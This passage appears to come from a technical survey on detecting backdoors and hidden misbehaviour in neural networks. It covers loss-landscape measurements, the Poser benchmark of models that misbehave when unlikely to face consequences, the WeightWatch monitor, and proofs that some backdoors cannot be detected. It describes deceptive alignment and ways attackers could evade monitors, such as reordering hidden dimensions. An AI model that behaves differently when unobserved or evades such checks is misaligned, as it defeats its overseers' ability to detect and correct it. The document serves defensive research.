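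A partial trigger such as (1.8, 1.8) still scores about 1, because the poisoned data doesn't determine exactly where the gate opens. A much rarer trigger might also keep its high score. If it appeared in one example in a million, the curvature would be only 0.0009, which would count as flat under many cutoffs.

### Measuring the LLC on other data

In example (a), if x₁ and x₂ vary independently in a second dataset, the LLC at the correct weights rises from ½ to 1. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) keep the trained weights and estimate the LLC from the loss on another distribution. They call the result the *data-refined LLC*. They can also vary only the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and hold the rest fixed.

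The definition of the LLC assumes that the trained weights are a local minimum of the new loss, and a hidden error violates that assumption. Suppose training in example (a) left w₂ at 1, and the second dataset has inputs with mean zero and mean square 1. Moving w₂ toward 0 then lowers the new loss. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 1, the estimator gives about −499, although a true LLC can't be negative. We can detect the error from this negative estimate, but also from the new loss itself, which is 0.5 instead of 0.

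An inspector could restore the assumption by using the behavioral loss, which always has its minimum at the trained weights. But the LLC on the second dataset is then 1 whether w₂ is 0 or 1, so the inspector can no longer use it to tell the faulty network from the correct one.

Wang and colleagues used the LLC to learn what different heads do in a two-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large text collection. The model had two *induction heads*, which help continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. The two heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary training text, but on code one had a clearly higher LLC. The researchers predicted that this head specialized in patterns common in code. When they disabled it, the model's predictions that worsened most tended to involve punctuation and special characters, as expected.

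Here the second dataset revealed a difference that the average over all the training text hid. But Wang and colleagues treat code as part of the training distribution, so the experiment concerns specialization on familiar data. They also caution that the true LLC of such a model is unknown, and they trust the ordering of the estimates more than their values.

### Susceptibilities

The susceptibilities described earlier don't require the weights to minimize the loss on the new data. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, give a formula for computing them without retraining. If φ is the property being averaged, h is the fraction of new data, and L and L′ are the losses on the training data and the new data, the susceptibility is

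χ = (1/nβ) · d⟨φ⟩/dh at h = 0, which equals −Cov(φ, L′ − L).

Here ⟨φ⟩ is the average of φ over the sampled weights, and the covariance needs only φ and the two losses at each sample.

In example (a), let φ be the free weight w₂, with a trained value of 1, and let the second dataset be the one above. The training loss doesn't constrain w₂, so its sampled values have mean 1 and variance 1/γ. The difference L′ − L is ½w₂², which gives χ = −1/γ. The minus sign means the new data would push the weight down. If the trained value were 0, the susceptibility would be 0. With suitable data and φ, a susceptibility can therefore reveal both a hidden error and the weight responsible for it, while the loss on the same data reveals only the error.

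Baker and colleagues choose a different φ, the rise in the training loss when only one component's weights vary. If the training data does not constrain any of a component's weights, φ is zero at every sampled setting, so its covariance with any other quantity is also zero. With clean training data, the backdoor gate would therefore have a susceptibility of zero even if every example in the second dataset contained the trigger. The theory assumes that every possible text has some positive probability in training, so an unseen trigger is formally rare rather than absent, but a sufficiently rare trigger would still give a susceptibility too small to measure.

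An inspector could avoid the blind spot by letting φ be the loss on a triggered example. Baker and colleagues note that this kind of choice gives a Bayesian version of influence functions. But the inspector must then supply the trigger both in the definition of φ and in the new data.

Baker and colleagues' main experiment used a transformer with 3 million parameters and 16 attention heads. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets and computed each head's susceptibility to every token in its context. The strongest pattern concerned word boundaries and accounted for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the five heads of a known induction circuit from the other eleven. This separation appeared in all four independently trained models. The researchers describe sampling quality as their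 main limitation. Each component also needs its own set of samples.

*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applies the method to a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. It maps 780,000 susceptibility vectors, one for each token in its context, and finds clusters for sentence openings, mathematics, code-like syntax and many other patterns. Clustering can reveal patterns nobody had thought to name, so an inspector doesn't need a separate dataset for each suspicion. But every vector comes from a text the researchers supplied, so the map doesn't include triggers that appear in none of those texts.

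## What happened when these methods were tried on models with hidden behavior?

In the few direct trials, measurements of the loss landscape detected hidden behavior poorly. Adding noise to a network's activations worked much better than adding noise to its weights. Comparing a fine-tuned model's weights with the original model's caught most backdoor triggers, but only once the triggers appeared in the input. Several trials also used inputs that already brought out the behavior, which makes detection easier.

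### Weight noise and activation noise

*Poser* (Clymer, Juang and Field, 2024) presents a benchmark of 324 pairs of language models, fine-tuned to choose actions in role-play scenarios. One model in each pair always behaves well, while the other misbehaves when it is unlikely to face consequences. A detector has to identify the misbehaving model using only inputs on which the two models behave identically, so comparing their answers doesn't help. Clymer and colleagues tested five strategies, and the best identified 98% of the misbehaving models, where guessing would identify half.

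That strategy adds random noise to the models' activations. It measures the length of the difference between a model's activations on two sets of prompts, called "clean" and "critical", then adds a random vector of that length, multiplied by a coefficient, to the activations at one layer. The model whose answers change more is suspected of having hidden behavior.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried a similar test in 2025 with noise in the weights. It measured *local volume*, the size of the region around the trained weights where the outputs stay close to the original ones. The method came from *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, which had reported that deliberately poisoned networks that generalized badly had smaller local volumes than unpoisoned ones. That result was encouraging, but bad generalization usually also lowers accuracy on held-out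 data, so it was an easier test than finding a behavior that ordinary inputs don't reveal. EleutherAI hypothesized that the outputs of a model engaged in deep strategizing might change more when its weights change slightly, which would also give it a smaller volume.

To estimate the volume, EleutherAI picked a random direction in weight space and found how far the weights could move before the KL divergence from the original outputs reached a target such as 0.01. It repeated this for 25 directions. For a small target κ, the distance along a unit direction v is about

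r = √(2κ / vᵀHv),

where H is the Hessian of the divergence. Averaged over random directions, vᵀHv equals the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues divided by the number of weights N. Each distance therefore mostly reflects the average curvature over all the weights, and directions that the prompts leave free add nothing to that average.

Twenty-five directions are also very few for estimating a volume. The volume is proportional to the average of r^N, so with only 1,000 weights, a direction with a 1% larger r counts about 21,000 times as much. A small sample can easily miss the directions that contribute most to the average. The paper that introduced the method claims only that the estimate correlates with the true volume, and suggests a slower sampling procedure that could serve as a check.

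EleutherAI compared two kinds of aligned model from the benchmark, a "truth-teller" and a "genie", with several misaligned "maximizers". The activation test worked again. Once the coefficient reached about 14, on a scale from 0 to 20, the misaligned models' outputs changed more than the aligned models' did. With weight noise, the misaligned models' outputs changed slightly less on average, the opposite of what EleutherAI had expected, but the difference was too small to separate the two groups well. The two tests still disagreed when EleutherAI measured both by KL divergence and confined the weight noise to layer 15, where it had added the activation noise.

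The choice of prompts makes the comparison harder to interpret. EleutherAI used clean and critical prompts from the CAA benchmark both to set the noise and to evaluate the models. It doesn't report whether the aligned and misaligned models gave the same answers to these prompts. If the critical prompts made the maximizers misbehave, the activation test was easier than the original task. The failure of weight noise would then be stronger evidence against that method, because the misbehavior would have been present in the data used to test it.

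### Why activation noise can succeed

In example (a), where the second input is always 0 in training, noise in the weights changes the output by e₁x₁, where e₁ is the noise in the first weight. This change is the same whether w₂ is 0 or 10. If we instead add noise with standard deviation s to each input, the output's standard deviation is s√(w₁² + w₂²), which is 2s for the weights (2, 0) and 10.2s for (2, 10). Input noise makes x₂ vary, which it never does in the training data, so it reveals the size of w₂, which no landscape measurement on that data could do.

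Layer 15's activations feed into every later layer, so adding noise to them tests those layers on inputs that ordinary prompts may never produce. The argument about the limits of training-loss measurements therefore doesn't apply. But the result still shows only that the output is sensitive to the noise. Networks with weights (2, 10) and (2, −10) are equally sensitive, and so is a network that correctly responds to x₂.

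The size of the noise may matter too. In the earlier backdoor gate, with t = (1, 1) and c = 3, the clean input (1, 1) leaves the gate closed by a margin of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each coordinate opens the gate about 0.02% of the time, and raising the standard deviation to 1 increases this to 24%. Such a mechanism would explain why the misaligned models stood out only at high coefficients, though neither group looked for one. The weight test scales its noise to produce a small, fixed change in the outputs, so it is less likely to open such a gate.

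### Detecting individual inputs

EleutherAI also tried local volume on *mechanistic anomaly detection*, the task of finding inputs that a model processes unusually. A detector is given a set of trusted inputs and then scores new ones. EleutherAI computed a separate local volume for each input and tried two scores. The first treated inputs with small volumes as anomalous. The second measured how far the weights could move along each of a fixed set of random directions, and flagged inputs whose list of distances was unlike those of the trusted inputs.

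The table compares these scores with detectors that look for unusual activations. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC used earlier, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Score | Mean AUROC | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Small local volume | 0.380 | 8 |
| Unusual list of distances | 0.572 | 10 |
| Activations, distance from trusted data | 0.741 | 10 |
| Activations, local outlier score | 0.762 | 10 |

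The first score ranked inputs backwards. Reversing it would give 0.620, still well below the activation methods, and a user would need labeled anomalies to know to reverse it. Several other methods, including one that used sparse autoencoder features, reached about 0.73.

Missing data can't explain this failure, because each measurement used the anomalous input itself. The failure also contrasts with the results of FOLD, the image detector described earlier, which relies on the loss having higher curvature on unfamiliar images. Higher curvature means a smaller local volume, but in these language models the anomalous inputs tended to have larger volumes than the normal ones.

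EleutherAI stopped working on local volume after these results and some earlier negative ones on inductive bias. It now measures how a model's behavior depends on its training data, and argues that training examples have meaning of their own, unlike individual parameters.

### The local learning coefficient in a gridworld

Elliott and colleagues got clearer results with the LLC on the cheese-seeking agents described earlier. Their grid has 11 × 11 open squares and no inner walls, which allows only 14,520 combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate regret exactly. They trained 25 agents with different seeds and estimated the LLC at six checkpoints in each of the three stages.

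| Stage | Behavior | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, through the cheese where possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

If the estimates in each stage followed a Gaussian distribution, a cutoff at 200 would misclassify about 6% of stage-2 checkpoints and 7% of stage-3 checkpoints. The estimates used nβ = 1,000 and a localization strength of 200. With these settings, the earlier formula implies that a direction needs a curvature of 0.2 to contribute half of its full amount, so the estimates leave out much of the fine structure.

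The LLC can be compared with two simpler measurements, the length of the weight vector and the regret. The length rose steadily, from about 70 to 77, and did not show the steps between stages. Regret did fall in steps, so the LLC might only repeat what regret already shows. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC and regret are linearly related, using the 23 runs that passed through all three stages, and rejected this with p ≈ 0.0001, but a curved relationship could also lead to that rejection. The LLC estimate also declined gradually during stage 3 while the behavior hardly changed, so it doesn't depend on behavior alone.

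These measurements used some levels with the cheese in the corner and some with it elsewhere. An inspector with the same levels could find the corner-seeking agents by calculating their regret, without the LLC. A harder test uses only levels with the cheese in the corner, where the agents of stages 2 and 3 both have zero regret.

Elliott and colleagues ran this test too. In the January 2026 version of their paper, they presented it among the main results and claimed that the LLC detects transitions between policies even on states where the policies have identical regret. The November 2026 revision leaves this claim out of the abstract and main results, and reports the measurements in an appendix. The transition from stage 2 to stage 3 is "frequently visible" there as a spike in the LLC estimate or a sudden change in its slope. Within each stage, the estimates varied much more than in the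 main experiment, both within runs and between seeds. The researchers think better sampling settings might reduce this variation, but they did not pursue this.

The agents can have equal regret and still act differently. When the cheese is in the top left corner, the mouse can start on any of 120 other squares, and on 100 of them both up and left lie on a shortest path. From the opposite corner there are 184,756 shortest paths. The definitions of stages 2 and 3 place the same restrictions on these levels, and neither fixes how often the agent should choose up over left. An agent that always goes up first and one that always goes left first both have zero regret, although their action probabilities are completely different.

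Agents can also differ in confidence. Suppose an agent takes a wrong step with probability 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the gap between the scores of the right and wrong moves. An agent with z = 5 errs 0.7% of the time and one with z = 10 errs 0.005% of the time, so both have almost no regret. If weight noise lowers each gap by 3, the error rates rise to 12% and 0.09%. The landscape around the two agents is therefore very different, even if they learned the same rule.

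The spikes could mean that the LLC detects a change in the agent's algorithm that doesn't show in the agent's behavior on these levels. They could also come from changes in which shortest path the agent takes or how confidently it takes it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to compare action probabilities on the corner levels before and after each transition. Elliott and colleagues suggest a further maze experiment that would use different levels for training and for estimating the LLC, to see whether changes in the LLC track performance on unfamiliar levels.

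Even a reliable spike would be of limited use for inspecting a finished agent, because detecting it requires checkpoints from training. The inspector would also need to know which side of the spike has the intended policy. Here the intended policy had the higher LLC, but EleutherAI had expected misaligned models to have unusually small volumes, which roughly correspond to a high LLC.

### Loss barriers between models

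An older line of work compares models with one another instead of measuring each separately. Take two networks with weights A and B and move along the straight line between them. The *loss barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss on this line exceeds the value interpolated from its two ends:

max over s of L((1 − s)A + sB) − (1 − s)L(A) − sL(B), with s between 0 and 1.

In 2022, Juneja and colleagues used such barriers to group the fine-tuned BERT models described earlier. They measured the loss on ordinary held-out examples and used HANS, the test for the word-overlap shortcut, only to interpret the groups. Ordinary examples were therefore enough to separate models whose behavior differed mainly on unfamiliar data.

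A barrier can separate solutions that have the same curvature. The earlier one-weight model fits perfectly, with equal curvature, at w = 1 and w = −1, but the loss halfway between them is ½, so a barrier of ½ separates them. The barrier doesn't show which solution gives the right answers on new inputs.

Unconstrained directions produce no loss barrier. In example (b), training loss is zero along the whole straight line from (2, 0) to (0, 2), although the networks at its two ends give different outputs on inputs outside the training data. An inspector with a trusted model could check whether a suspect model lies in the same low-loss region, but passing would not rule out a difference along an unconstrained direction.

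The BERT comparison also had favorable conditions, since it had 100 models to group and they all shared a starting point. The models' answers on familiar inputs also differed slightly.

### Narrow and general misalignment

*Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behavior to misbehave on unrelated questions, as GPT-4o did after training on insecure code. In 2025, Turner, Soligo and colleagues asked why training produces this general misbehavior when a narrower change would also fit the data. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, which normally makes them misbehave on other subjects too. To confine the bad behavior to medicine, they added a penalty for changing the model's outputs on other subjects.

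The general solution reached a given loss on the medical data with a smaller change to the weights than the narrow solution did. Perturbing the weight change also raised the loss less for the general solution.

A two-weight model shows how the efficiency could arise. Suppose fine-tuning must shift its output on medical questions by 1. Weight g acts on a strong feature present in all questions, and weight n acts on a weaker feature present only in medical ones. The shift is 2g + n on medical questions and 2g on the rest. The general solution, (g, n) = (½, 0), and the narrow solution, (0, 1), both fit the medical data, but the narrow solution's weight vector is twice as long. Gradient descent from zero ends at (0.4, 0.2), which shifts the output on other questions by 0.8, so most of the misbehavior generalizes.

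In this linear model, the curvature is the same at both solutions, so noise of a fixed size raises the loss equally at both. Noise proportional to the length of the solution raises the loss four times as much at the narrow one, so the difference in length can account for part of a difference in stability.

In this experiment, the solution with the wider misbehavior was more stable. The poisoned networks mentioned earlier had smaller local volumes, meaning they were less stable, and EleutherAI's misaligned models were about as stable as the aligned ones. High or low sensitivity to weight noise is therefore not a warning sign of hidden behavior by itself.

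Both models give bad medical advice, so the comparison relies on data where they behave broadly alike. But the researchers had to train both, while an inspector normally has one model and no narrow counterpart to compare it with. The general misbehavior in these models is also easy to find, since it appears on ordinary questions outside medicine.

### Comparing a model with its base

When developers fine-tune a published base model, subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights shows every change that fine-tuning made, including changes along directions that clean data does not constrain. In example (a), if the base model has w₂ = 0 and the fine-tuned model has w₂ = 10, the subtraction shows the difference even though the training loss has the same shape around both models.

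Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, turned this into a monitor for language models. Their method, WeightWatch, has four steps:

1. In each layer, take two matrices that write into the model's running activations, and subtract the base model's version of each to get a difference ΔW.
2. Decompose each difference as ΔW = Σᵢ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, the *singular value decomposition*, and keep the 20 output directions uᵢ with the largest σᵢ.
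3. Run ordinary conversations through the model and record the smallest and largest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction.
4. Flag any new input that falls outside the recorded range for any direction, then widen the range to include it.

The decomposition helps because it splits the change in a layer's output for an activation a into separate terms, ΔW·a = Σᵢ σᵢ(vᵢ·a)uᵢ. If the backdoor accounts for one of the larger terms, an input that triggers it should push the output strongly along that term's uᵢ.

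False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more conversations. Among n comparable conversations, the latest has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 conversations.

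Zhong and Raghunathan tested models with backdoors that make them comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. Most of the models came from other groups' published work, but Zhong and Raghunathan trained the fully fine-tuned ones themselves. They calibrated the monitor on WildChat and UltraChat, two large collections of chatbot conversations. The table gives the share of triggered conversations that the monitor flagged by the end of the model's reply.

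| How the backdoor was trained | Triggered conversations flagged | False alarms on calibration data |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank fine-tuning, four trigger types | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Low-rank fine-tuning, a multi-trigger attack | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Full fine-tuning, three trigger types | 56.4–98.6% | 0.97–1.04% |
| Poisoned reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Calibration data can hide a trigger, as the result for the multi-trigger attack shows. The attack's trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in the calibration conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan believe this made the triggered activations look normal. The monitor did much better when they repeated the test with other trigger words.

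On five models with backdoors from poisoned reinforcement learning, WeightWatch caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts with a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. Two other detectors did worse at the same limit. A baseline that measured how far the fine-tuned model's activations were from the base model's caught 11.5% to 97.4%, so access to the base model wasn't enough by itself. BEAT, a published detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught 0% to 17%. BEAT had done better in its own paper, which measured false alarms on 100 short prompts. The conversations in this test were more varied and included attempts to bypass safety training, which are hard to distinguish from planted triggers.

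The weight-based directions were also more useful than patterns in the activations alone. *Principal component analysis* finds the directions along which activations vary most. In one poisoned model, it separated triggered prompts from clean ones when the data contained 313 triggered examples, but not when it contained 10. One direction from the weight difference cleanly separated the two kinds of prompts, whether or not the request was harmful.

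In its standard form, WeightWatch needs the base model's weights, which it subtracts from the fine-tuned model's. Zhong and Raghunathan also tried decomposing the fine-tuned weights directly, and detection was perfect for some models and nearly random for others. Even when the base model is available, an attacker who knows the method could reorder the fine-tuned model's hidden dimensions, which leaves its behavior the same but makes the subtraction meaningless. The weight difference would then be suspiciously large, so a defender could notice the tampering but couldn't tell what the backdoor does.

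The monitor identifies a trigger only when it arrives, so to audit models before release, the researchers instead examined the conversations that produced the most extreme values along each direction. In the open models OLMo and Qwen, many of these were requests to write prompts for image generators. The word "Midjourney", the name of one such generator, appeared in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme conversations but in only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. The researchers confirmed from the fine-tuning data that the model had trained on such requests. This kind of audit finds only behaviors that the supplied conversations elicit, so, as Zhong and Raghunathan acknowledge, it can't find a backdoor if none of the conversations contains the trigger.

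### Which successes used only matching behavior?

Of these successes, only the 98% result of Clymer and colleagues came from a test that restricted the detector to inputs on which the models behave identically. The detector added noise to the activations and chose between two models, one of which was known to be benign. Someone inspecting a single model would also need to know how much its answers should change under the same noise.

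Among the landscape measurements, loss barriers came closest to revealing hidden behavior. They were measured on familiar data, where the models had nearly equal accuracy but did not give identical answers, and the method needed many models. Turner, Soligo and colleagues compared two solutions on data that both had learned to fit, but they had to construct the narrow solution first. The LLC was measured on corner levels where the agents had matching regret, but they may not have chosen the same actions, and the estimates were noisy.

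WeightWatch obtains its directions from two sets of weights, without any data, so it can find a direction that a backdoor uses even when ordinary conversations contain no triggers. But its detection rates were measured on inputs that contained the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan did not test whether someone could tell a backdoored model from one with harmless fine-tuning by looking at the directions alone.

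## Could any inspection of a network rule out a hidden trigger?

No inspection method can rule out a hidden trigger in every possible network. The methods described so far had specific weaknesses, such as relying on data that never activated the trigger, but some limits apply to every method. These limits are strictest for a defender who inspects the network in advance. Checking each input as it arrives is easier, and it provably works for some kinds of function.

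### Inspecting in advance and checking each input

A defender who inspects a network before use has to find a trigger or establish that there isn't one. A network that takes 100 yes/no values has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, far too many to try. A defender who checks inputs at run time only has to judge each one as it arrives, and will receive the trigger if an attacker uses it. This protects the network's users, but the network may still contain a trigger that nobody has used.

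*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that cryptographic methods can hide a trigger in a network so that no efficient inspection can distinguish the network from an ordinary one.

Advance inspection also has a statistical limit that more computation can't remove. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who replaces a fraction of the training examples, and a detector that must decide whether this happened. To make the task easier, the detector is given the training data and the exact distribution of clean examples. Even with this help, if there are infinitely many possible examples, every detector does no better than random guessing against some combination of clean distribution and attack.

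If there are K possible examples, a detector with error rate α needs a training set of at least about √(βK ln(1/(2α))) examples, where β is the largest overlap allowed between the clean and poisoned distributions. For examples made of 100 yes/no features, with β = ½ and α = 10%, the minimum is about 10¹⁵.

If the two distributions don't overlap, a detector with access to the training data can identify the attack from a single poisoned example. If each of 10,000 training examples has a 0.1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that none are is about 0.005%. A detector that sees only the trained weights has no such guarantee.

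The theorem concerns detectors that must work against every attack, so a detector could still succeed against particular ones. Pichler and colleagues conclude that any detector must rely on some assumption about the attacker, whether stated or not. They also observe that most published defenses were tested only on backdoored models, so their false-alarm rates on clean models are unknown.

### The defendability game

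*Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) models run-time checking as a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a class F of functions that output 0 or 1 on every input, such as all networks with a given architecture.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
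2. A random draw from D determines the trigger x\*.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f\* from F. It must differ from f on x\*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss determines whether the defender receives f with a new random input, or f\* with the trigger.
5. The defender decides which pair it is, using the function's full description and as many further samples from D as needed.

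The class is *ε-defendable* with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with 1/2 for guessing.

The order of the first two steps is essential. Suppose each function in F answers 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x\* in advance could choose an f that answers 1 on x\* and an f\* that answers 1 on some other random input. The attacker would then have removed the unusual output at x\* instead of adding one. Whether given f or f\*, the defender would see a function with one random special input and an unrelated random input, so no method could tell the two cases apart.

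The trigger in this game comes from D, so it is a rare input within the support. If it lay outside the support, the defender could win by flagging every unfamiliar input, but in practice this would also flag harmless ones. To tell triggers from harmless inputs, the defender would need to know what the original function does on unfamiliar inputs. Example (a), where the second input is always 0 in training, shows that samples from D may not determine the function's behavior there.

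### Defense with unlimited computation

If the defender has unlimited time, the result depends almost entirely on the *VC dimension* of F, which is the size d of the largest set of inputs on which functions in F can produce every possible pattern of 0s and 1s. For example, functions that output 1 when a number is above some threshold have d = 1. They can output either 0 or 1 on a single number, but on two numbers they can never output 1 for the smaller and 0 for the larger.

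Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − ½(d − 1)ε, with ½ replacing either bound if it falls below ½. Defense therefore works when ε is much smaller than 1/d. A smaller ε helps the defender because it leaves the attacker fewer functions to choose from.

The defense that achieves this adapts a voting method by Hanneke and colleagues. It tries to predict what the original function would have answered:

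1. Draw about 1/(5ε) inputs from D and label them with the function received.
2. Use only these examples to predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat with new samples many times.
4. Flag the input if most of the predictions differ from the answer of the function received.

If the function received is f\*, each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input where f\* differs from f. Most of the predictions are therefore based only on examples of the original behavior, so they tend to give the original answer on the trigger. Larger samples would make each prediction more accurate but would include altered answers more often.

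With d = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁵, each vote uses 20,000 examples, and with enough votes the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time. If d is a billion, the same guarantee requires ε = 10⁻¹² and 200 billion examples per vote. The prediction method used in the proof also takes exponential time.

### Sampling nearby functions

A second defense is closer to the landscape methods. The full version of the paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), describes it in an appendix that develops earlier results by Vaintrob, the critic of LLC estimates. The defender draws a random function h with probability proportional to

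P(h) exp(−m·dist(h, f′)),

where f′ is the function received, P is a prior over F, and dist is the fraction of inputs from D on which two functions disagree. The defender flags the suspect input if h and f′ give different answers on it.

The formula resembles the one for LLC sampling, with disagreement in place of loss. m must be large enough to keep h close enough to f′ to be accurate, but small enough that h does not reproduce the backdoor. With m = 1/ε and a suitable prior, the guarantee is only a logarithmic factor weaker than that of the voting defense.

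The appendix suggests approximating this distribution by adding Gaussian noise to the trained weights, which avoids training new networks and would be much like a local ensemble. However, the theorem doesn't cover this approximation, and a related test, EleutherAI's local volumes for individual inputs, ranked anomalous inputs backwards.

### Defense in limited time

A practical defender needs a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Christiano and colleagues call a class *efficiently defendable* if such a method exists whenever ε is small enough. If an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class from examples, the class is efficiently defendable, because the voting defense can use that algorithm to make its predictions.

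The converse is false, at least for functions that can consult a shared table of random answers. A class of random functions is too hard to learn, but any two functions in the class differ on about half of all inputs. The attacker then has no valid f\* to choose, so the defender can accept everything. The same separation is conjectured, but not proven, for functions that a computer can evaluate efficiently without such a table.

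Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. These are networks of logic gates in which the number of gates grows polynomially with the input size. An attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input so that no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing, even when given that input. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so no efficient run-time check works for all neural networks.

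Decision trees are more favorable to the defender. They test one input variable at a time and follow a branch until they reach a leaf, which holds the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender can count the distinct variables tested on the way to the leaf and flag the input if there are too many.

Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants 99% confidence. The defender then flags any input whose path tests 17 or more variables. A random input reaches any given leaf at least that deep with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, so across all such leaves, false alarms occur on less than 1% of random inputs.

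Now suppose the trigger reaches a leaf at depth 16 or less in the original tree. Every input that shares the trigger's leaf in both trees gets the wrong answer from the altered tree. If the trigger's path in the altered tree also tested at most 16 variables, at least one input in 2³², or about 2 in 10 billion, would get the wrong answer. The theorem requires ε to be below 1 in 10 billion here, so that path must test more than 16 variables, and the defender flags it.

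This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Christiano and colleagues call it *mechanistic* because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of comparing that answer with its answers on other inputs.

Looking for parts of a network that ordinary inputs leave dormant can fail to reveal a trigger. Thomas Read found a way to alter a logical formula that defeats a simple version of this check. The original formula outputs 1 when its last two inputs, xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, are both 1. The altered formula gives a different output only on (1, …, 1, 0), but each of its gates receives every combination of inputs at least one-eighth of the time.

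The altered formula is a chain of stages. When xₙ is 0, the chain checks whether all the other inputs are 1. When xₙ is 1, each stage passes on its own input, so no gate is dormant, even though with 30 inputs the two formulas differ on only about one input in a billion. Rewriting the formula would expose the rare condition, so a mechanistic defense might have to simplify a function before examining it.

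### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender can sometimes avoid the trigger without knowing what it is. Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the defender picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results. Each call receives a random-looking input, so the chance that any of the three is wrong is at most 45%. Taking the majority answer over many choices of u makes an error very unlikely, even if the program is always wrong on the pair (x, y).

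They extend the idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function. In their setting the attacker may choose the input, which the defendability game doesn't allow. But the defense needs an assumption about the correct answers, and it needs nature, not the attacker, to choose the distribution. It also aims for an answer that is accurate on average and doesn't depend on the backdoor, and this may differ from the original function's answer.

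The method still needs ordinary inputs that can be combined to produce the suspect one. In example (b), the two coordinates of every ordinary input are equal, so any sum or difference of those inputs also has equal coordinates. No combination produces (1, −1), so linearity alone doesn't determine the correct answer there.

### From worst-case attackers to trained networks

These theorems cover the worst function an attacker could choose from a class, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces a network that is hard to check. Gradient descent on natural data may leave traces that a deliberate attacker would remove, such as the large weight changes that WeightWatch uses. Christiano and colleagues consider it unlikely that training would produce their cryptographic construction, but note that a trained network could be hard to understand in a less formal way.

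The positive results may not carry over to trained networks either. The paper studies backdoors as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI system cooperates only when it detects that it is in training. Such a system's trigger would depend on its own reasoning rather than a random draw. The voting defense also trains new models on the suspect model's answers, and similar training may have caused the problem. If a mouse learned to seek the corner because the cheese was always there, a copy trained on its behavior in the same levels would probably seek the corner too.

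Access to the training process could help. In the talk *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (2024), Hilton points out that a defender who knew the attacker's secret key could defeat the cryptographic construction. He suggests examining the training data and watching the model during training to see when a backdoor appears.

More recently, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) identified a limit on what an attacker can achieve through poisoned data. The paper considers a secret rule that determines which inputs are triggers and reaches the network only through the labels of training examples. To install the backdoor, the attacker must get the network to learn the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labeled examples from the same distribution can repeat the attacker's training and recover an approximation of the rule. If the rule is too hard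 to learn efficiently, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way.

Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the rule depended on one secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When recovering the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance. The result doesn't cover attackers who edit weights directly or control the randomness used in training. It also assumes the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger, so it concerns reconstructing the rule of a known backdoor, not detecting whether a network has one.

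Other recent work supports computing after the input arrives. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) construct a task where, under cryptographic assumptions, a defender who does extra computation after seeing an attack can withstand attackers that defeat every fixed model with the same training budget. Their attacks are adversarial inputs, not planted triggers.

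*SpecGuard* (2026) monitors language models during speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes words and a larger one accepts or rejects them. A trigger that sharply changes the larger model's output should cause more rejections. The paper proves a tradeoff between a backdoor's strength and its ability to evade this monitor. Detection depends on the two models' outputs differing, so it could be weaker if the small model has the same backdoor.
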